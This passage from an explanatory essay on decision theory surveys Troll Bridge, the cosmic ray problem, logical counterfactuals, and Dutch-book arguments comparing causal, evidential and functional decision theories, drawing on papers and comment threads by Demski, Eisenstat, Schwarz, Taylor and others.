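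The argument barely changes. If PA proved that crossing yields −10 in some round, the agent could cross in that round only by exploring or because crossing had probability zero, and either way it would get −10. So, as before, PA proves by Löb's theorem that crossing yields −10.

Demski reports a more striking result, without giving a proof, for an agent that uses a logical inductor. This agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Once it finds the proof that crossing is bad, it never chooses to cross again, even though the bridge hasn't changed. Its record of safe crossings can't outweigh a statement it now considers proved.

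The result depends on how much proofs move market prices. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) studies an earlier version in which the agent gets 1 for crossing successfully, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. If prices jump to 100 percent as soon as something is proved, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard logical inductor has a similar weakness because it limits traders by how much they could lose, and a trader who bets on a proved statement can't lose. Even a trader with little money can then buy an enormous number of shares and outbid everyone else. A proof that crossing fails would therefore convince the agent, which is the step that the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

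The post proposes limiting how many shares each trader can trade at once. A trader who starts with enough money and backs crossing can then keep its price just above 50 cents, so the agent would still cross even if a proof against crossing appeared. This breaks the step that Löb's theorem needs, so the argument no longer produces such a proof. The post calls this solution "horribly hacky". It relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, on the right choice of initial traders, and on news of past crossings reaching the market without a bias toward explosions.

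### Learners that don't reason about themselves

An ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards without proving anything, can also fail at the bridge. If it crosses only when exploring, the troll blows up the bridge each time, and it learns that crossing is bad. Demski doesn't count this as Troll Bridge because the learner's failure depends on its starting beliefs, while the logical agent fails whatever it believed at first. A learner that starts out expecting crossing to go well will choose to cross, get 10 and keep crossing.

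A harsher troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings. No learner could then build up that record. Demski finds this uninteresting, because a learner is right to stop crossing if the bridge blows up every time.

By this test, the cosmic ray problem is closer to the reinforcement learner's failure than to Troll Bridge, so Troll Bridge is the harder case for anyone who defends EDT by blaming the agent's prior.

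### The earlier counterexample about proof length

According to Demski, Troll Bridge began as an objection to Garrabrant's conjecture that short proofs could identify logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if something logically false were true. Informally, the conjecture is that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q would really follow from P. This would give the right answer in the simple five-and-ten problem, where the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is very short.

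In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat refuted the conjecture. In his example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

PA proves that action 1 yields 0. The proof adds to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Under this assumption, the payoff must be 10, so PA is consistent. The agent's search must also have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves from the code that the agent takes action 1, so it proves the added assumption. Adding a statement that a consistent theory already proves creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. All of this reasoning can be carried out within the enlarged theory, which therefore proves its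 own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so PA refutes the assumption.

PA does not prove that action 1 yields anything other than 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat also gave a version that limits the length of the agent's search, so that both results are provable. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that it yields 10 must exceed the limit, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

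Eisenstat called the reasoning "causally backwards" because the search causes the action, but the proof starts from the action and infers that the search succeeded. In a causal model, one imagines a different action by cutting the action's links to its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat argued that logic had no good equivalent of this.

Researchers kept working on proof length for a while. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a revised conjecture from discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, which required a more general notion of probability.

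### Taking an action as a symptom

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because he has never been satisfied with the usual set-up of that problem. In both, a hidden fault makes the agent more likely to take an action and also causes some harm, and the agent avoids the action because it would be a sign of the fault. The cosmic ray problem has the same structure:

| Problem | Hidden fault | Action it produces | Harm it causes |
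|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | A lesion | Smoking | Cancer |
| Cosmic ray | A ray strikes the agent | Taking the $100 | A $1,000 check-up |
| Troll Bridge | Inconsistent logic | Crossing | An explosion |

Demski thinks proof-based agents resemble EDT agents because both evaluate a possible action as if they had observed it, adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. An agent that saw itself take the $100 would have evidence of a cosmic ray, and one that saw itself on the bridge would have evidence that its logic had failed.

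The cosmic ray problem and Troll Bridge differ in the kind of evidence the agent can get. Cosmic rays do sometimes strike, but if PA is consistent, the agent in the simplest version of Troll Bridge never crosses, so it never finds out whether its expectation about the bridge was right.

### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

Gurkenglas, a reader of the post, restated the argument so that it sounded sensible. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I should not cross.

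Demski thought this was neither obviously sane nor obviously wrong, and replied with an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the plan will fail. The player might then avoid the move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it. Demski argued that a player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether it is insane.

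Gurkenglas answered that a weak player who only suspects there is a forced mate is right to be wary of queen sacrifices, and that a player who has made several bad moves today should expect to make more. Demski conceded both points and agreed that if Troll Bridge were like these cases, the agent's reasoning would make sense. But he still held that expecting to play badly after a move can't count against it if that expectation is the only reason to think the move is bad.

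This favours Gurkenglas on the proof-based agent, which has a reason to distrust crossing before it considers any circular argument. It crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea, and if its logic is sound, no proof can show that the bridge is safe. Demski has the better argument about the agent that weighs risks, which has no such reason to distrust crossing. Gurkenglas's first step is false for this agent because it doesn't need a proof to cross. It could cross because the odds were good, and the troll would then leave it alone. Only the proof that crossing is bad rules this out, and that proof works only because the agent would obey it.

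The agent's conclusion is still true, as one commenter explained. Someone who knew the agent's source code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The commenter argued that an observer is right to infer this, but that the agent shouldn't use the inference to decide what to do. The same goes for the cosmic ray agent's accurate belief about the $100.

A defender can also complain that the problem is unfair, since Demski redesigns the troll whenever someone redesigns the agent. Demski accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard and doesn't claim that such situations are common. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. The complaint would be stronger if the troll punished every way of crossing, but in the probabilistic version the troll spares any agent whose reason for crossing is that it expects to gain.

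Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it might also stop before its other estimates were reliable. Dropping the chicken rule is no better, because it would bring back the five-and-ten problem's spurious proofs, which he considers much more common.

The remaining options are to weaken the agent's trust in proofs, as *Passing Troll Bridge* does, or to stop using "crossing implies −10" as the value of crossing. Demski prefers the second, and in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he looks for an agent that accepts everything it proves but evaluates its actions separately.

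## Separating what an action would do from what it reveals

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent that separates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones takes the $100, because imagining that action doesn't make a cosmic ray seem any more likely. But when the agent imagines an action, it has to drop some correlations and keep others, and nobody has a complete rule for deciding which.

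### What CDT drops

CDT ignores every correlation except those between an action and its effects. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can lead to a worse outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent gives its opponent the same probability r of cooperating whichever action it considers. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2r and defecting 2r + 1, so the agent defects whatever r is. Its copy does the same, and both get 1 when they could have had 2. Identical programs can't choose differently, so the agent was weighing outcomes that could never occur.

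The other party need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know an agent well enough to predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

CDT is also incomplete, because someone has to supply a causal graph in which the agent's action is a single node. Such a graph is hard to draw when the agent is made of many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines. A cosmic ray that strikes the brain midway through a decision raises the same difficulty, because the modeller must say whether the ray comes before the action or is part of it.

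### What a logical counterfactual has to settle

Under FDT, an agent keeps its correlation with a copy by imagining a different output for the program they both run. Soares and Fallenstein tried to define this with a graph that has nodes for programs as well as events. The agent changes the node for its own program and follows the consequences.

Whoever draws such a graph must recognise the agent's program elsewhere in the world, even in disguise or in another programming language, and must know how far the change spreads. An opponent that copies the agent 80 percent of the time clearly depends on the agent's program, but it is much less clear how the change should affect an opponent that acts on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for this and weren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

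In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) published objections from a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows. If FDT works that way, anything follows from supposing that the program returns "$100", including that a ray has struck, and the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem arise again.

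Schwarz also doubted that the agent's beliefs would stay coherent. While the agent supposes that its function returns a false output, it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which contradict that output. The function's output on one problem is also a general fact, not an event at some time and place, so the agent needs to know whether its outputs on other problems stay fixed. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

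Schwarz suggested supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this" instead, which could be true. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to different functions in different possible situations, so an agent can imagine running another algorithm without imagining that arithmetic is different. Kocurek thinks this is enough for most people, who don't know their own algorithm. But an artificial agent that can read its source code may hold that code fixed while imagining another output, in which case it has to suppose something impossible.

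For such agents, Kocurek answers the worry about coherence by separating the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. An agent that supposes "A and not A" is in effect reinterpreting "not", and its probabilities can still obey the usual laws as the theorist states them. Kocurek grants that this isn't a complete theory, since there are a vast number of possible reinterpretations and the agent must settle on a few reasonable ones.

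### A Dutch book against the difference

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski tries to constrain counterfactual expectations without first defining them. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, it is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens.

His example is Death in Damascus. Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or run. The more a CDT agent expects to stay, the better running looks, and vice versa, so Demski has it take each action with probability one half. When it imagines either action, it holds Death's location fixed and expects a 50 percent chance of survival. Once it has acted, it expects to die. The bookmaker makes two offers:

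1. In the same act as choosing where to go, the agent may pay 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if it survives. By its counterfactual expectations, this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it buys the ticket.
2. Immediately afterwards, before the agent observes anything new, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for 3 if it survives. The agent now thinks survival impossible, so it accepts.

The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5. The agent can foresee the second trade, but the bookmaker will offer it whether or not the agent buys the ticket, so the ticket still looks worth buying.

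Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer made a related argument in *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*. A seller who predicts a buyer's choice with 75 percent accuracy offers two boxes for $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box they predicted the buyer would not take. At least one box must contain money, so a CDT buyer thinks one of them has at least a 50 percent chance of holding $3, and buys it. The box the buyer picks holds $3 only a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 25 cents, which an EDT buyer avoids by declining.

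### The cosmic ray objection

Alex Appel, who comments as Diffractor, tested Demski's argument on a version of the cosmic ray problem. Going left has a utility of 0, going right has a utility of −10, and a ray strike reduces utility by a further 1,000. The agent prefers left and almost never goes right unless a ray has struck it. The expected utility of going right is therefore −10 when evaluated counterfactually and about −1,010 when evaluated conditionally.

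Appel reasoned that the bookmaker must get the agent to go right to exploit this gap. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. Going right with the ticket yields −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which beats going left. The bookmaker then plans to buy the ticket back for 0.5, expecting the agent to take its own action as a sign of a ray and think the ticket worthless. But the agent went right because of the ticket, so it has no reason to suspect a ray and won't sell. Appel concluded that the Dutch book works in Death in Damascus but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

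Demski replied that the bets could be too small to affect the choice. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of a ray and a one-in-a-billion chance of exploration. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. While deciding, it can sell the ticket for a tenth of a millionth of a unit. An agent that buys the ticket and then sells it loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit.

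These numbers don't quite guarantee a loss. An agent that imagines going left has no use for the ticket and sells it. But an agent that imagines going right assigns a one in a million chance to a ray, which makes the ticket worth about two millionths. It would therefore keep the ticket at that price.

### The revised argument

The argument that Demski published in October 2020 closes this gap with a better contract. Let c be the counterfactual expectation of some action and e its conditional expectation, and suppose that c is higher. If the agent takes the action, the contract pays its holder c minus the utility that the agent actually gets. Otherwise it pays nothing. (If e is higher, the payment changes sign.)

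For going right in Appel's problem, c is −10.001 once it includes the ordinary chance of a ray. The contract therefore pays 999.999 if the agent goes right and a ray has struck, and costs its holder 0.001 if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. With Demski's probabilities, the trades could go like this:

| When | Offer | What the agent thinks the contract is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
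| Before deciding | Buy the contract for 0.0008 | About 0.001: a one in a million chance of going right, times a gap of about 1,000 | It buys |
| While deciding, imagining left | Sell it back for 0.0004 | 0, because the contract is void | It sells |
| While deciding, imagining right | Sell it back for 0.0004 | 0, because it expects a utility of exactly c | It sells |

The agent loses 0.0004 whichever action it chooses. This loss is far too small to offset the 10-unit difference between left and right, which answers Appel's objection.

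The argument rests on several assumptions. The action must have a positive probability, or the agent would pay nothing for the contract. The agent must bet according to its conditional expectations before the decision and its counterfactual expectations during it. The offers must not change how likely each action is. Demski thinks this last assumption is no worse here than in other Dutch book arguments, which also assume that adding bets leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. He also denies that the bookmaker has an unfair advantage, because the bookmaker needs only the agent's own expectations and probabilities.

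A defender of CDT might say that the agent sensibly changes its mind once it knows what it is doing. Demski answers that the agent learns nothing between the two offers. Even if the agent did learn something, it would sell the contract back whatever it learned, so it should not have bought the contract.

A commenter raised a more damaging objection by asking where the small probabilities of the other actions come from. If they come from forced exploration, the agent sells the contract as part of its preferred action, but the contract has value only when the agent does something else. Likewise, a ray that sends the agent right might also undo the sale. The agent would then still hold the contract in exactly the rounds when it pays. Demski answered that CDT is supposed to give good advice to any agent, including one that explores, and that it advises this agent to accept a Dutch book.

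The commenter's objection seems right for the cosmic ray problem. The −10 is the value of choosing to go right, and the −1,010 is the value of ending up on the right, usually without having chosen to. If a ray strikes after the choice, both expectations of choosing right are close to −10, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

Demski's case for agreement is stronger when an agent deliberately takes an action repeatedly. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) describes a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move first. The agent always gets 0, though by its causal reckoning the other move would always have paid 1. It can't predict its own choice, so it expects one half from each move and keeps playing even when it could collect one quarter for sitting out. Demski thinks that an agent shouldn't hold counterfactual expectations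 that its own experience could systematically correct. But as he points out, this principle doesn't apply to an action that the agent never takes. The Dutch book also gets smaller as the action becomes less likely.

### Equal, but not computed from each other

Demski uses Troll Bridge to argue that an agent should not simply use the conditional expectation and follow EDT, even if the two expectations should agree. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he proposes that they should agree in real situations but that the agent should not compute one from the other. They can then differ in a hypothetical situation inside a proof.

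Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for staying. In the Troll Bridge proof, we suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and infer that the agent would not cross. Demski blocks this inference by having the agent choose by its counterfactual expectation, which is still 10 under the supposition, although the conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10. The agent crosses because it expects to gain, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore no longer make the statement true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. Without that proof, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be 10, so the two expectations never actually differ.

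The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross anyway. No one could then cross safely, and refusing would be sensible.

The same reasoning works for the choice between $1 and $100. An agent that values taking the $100 at nearly $100 takes it and comes to expect that it will, which raises the conditional expectation to match. The two measures still differ for the $1, which the agent now takes only when a ray strikes, just as they differ for going right in Appel's version. Neither difference affects the choice, because the rejected action is worse by both measures.

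### Why the theory is unfinished

Demski still needs a reason for the two expectations to agree. He first considers letting an agent hold almost any counterfactual beliefs, provided that its belief about the action it takes matches what happens. He calls this permissive CDT and rejects it, because it lets the two expectations differ in the way his Dutch book exploits. It can also stop an agent from learning.

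He shows this with a repeated Newcomb's problem that has a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. The agent might hold either of two beliefs, where P is its probability of taking one box:

| Belief | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The contents are already fixed | 10P | 1 + 10P |
| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

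Suppose P is one half and the agent takes one box. It gets $10. The first belief predicted $5 and the second predicted $10. But an agent that holds the first belief concludes that the big box was full and that taking both would have paid $11. No later observation can refute this, because the agent didn't take both. In a logical inductor, a trader who had bet on the second belief would probably lose the money staked on taking both boxes, and would gain nothing from that belief's better prediction.

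Conditional contracts would avoid this because they refund bets on actions that aren't taken. But their prices normally reflect what has been proved, so the agent would fail at Troll Bridge again. Demski would like a contract whose price doesn't have to reflect a proof that crossing is bad, as long as crossing never actually goes badly.

This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. Some philosophers deny that the formula is a definition so that they can condition on events of probability zero, but as far as Demski knows, they keep it everywhere else. He would drop it even for possible events. His agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because a contract on an action the agent never takes would never settle. He thought these ideas had a good chance of working, but he had "not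 yet concretely constructed any way out".

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor (2020) argues that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals is possible, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually runs into a contradiction. Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can compare what follows from each. Taylor acknowledges that an agent can fall for a spurious counterfactual if it becomes sure of its action too early. In the comments, she agrees that this approach probably needs the chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for it.

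In her second alternative, the agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose a robot knows that its program returns X and asks what would have happened if it had done Y. It should conclude that it would have had a different program. This makes the imagined world coherent, and a proof that the actual program returns X implies nothing about the value of Y. Spurious proofs do no harm, and Taylor thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

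Demski objected that a world in which the agent had a different program might also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite this record. The most likely world containing such a program might be one where going right pays 100, and the agent would then go right. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser's program picking the worse option, and that an agent that goes right should infer that it isn't a perfect optimiser. She compared this to the smoking lesion problem and expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. The cosmic ray agent makes a similar inference when it treats the better action as a sign that something is wrong with it, so Taylor's approach may not avoid the cosmic ray problem.

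In a later proposal on LessWrong, the agent values an action by calculating what the world would return if, for this one decision, its program were replaced by one that simply takes that action. The replacement happens only in the calculation. In the five-and-ten problem, the program substituted for taking the $10 always returns 10, so running the world's code gives a proof in PA of the right value. The calculation has no "if" clause that could be false and so allow a spurious proof. In the simplest version of Troll Bridge, PA would prove neither 10 nor −10 for crossing, assuming that PA is sound, which is closer to the uncertainty Demski thought the agent should have.

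One reader objected that the substitution is basically CDT's intervention, and so might fail on the harder problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve, where the same program may act in more than one place. The proposal's author answered that the aim was only to make very simple decisions work, and conceded that an agent built this way would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each side can read the other's code, even against an opponent that cooperates whenever its own cooperation is what gets the other side to cooperate.

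More recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returned to conditional expectations. It studies agents whose model of the world includes their own actions, and evaluates each action by conditioning on it. It notes that without restrictions on the model, an agent might take an action its model had given probability zero, leaving the conditional expectation undefined. Giving every action a positive probability prevents this but doesn't help the cosmic ray agent, whose conditional expectation of −$900 is already well defined.
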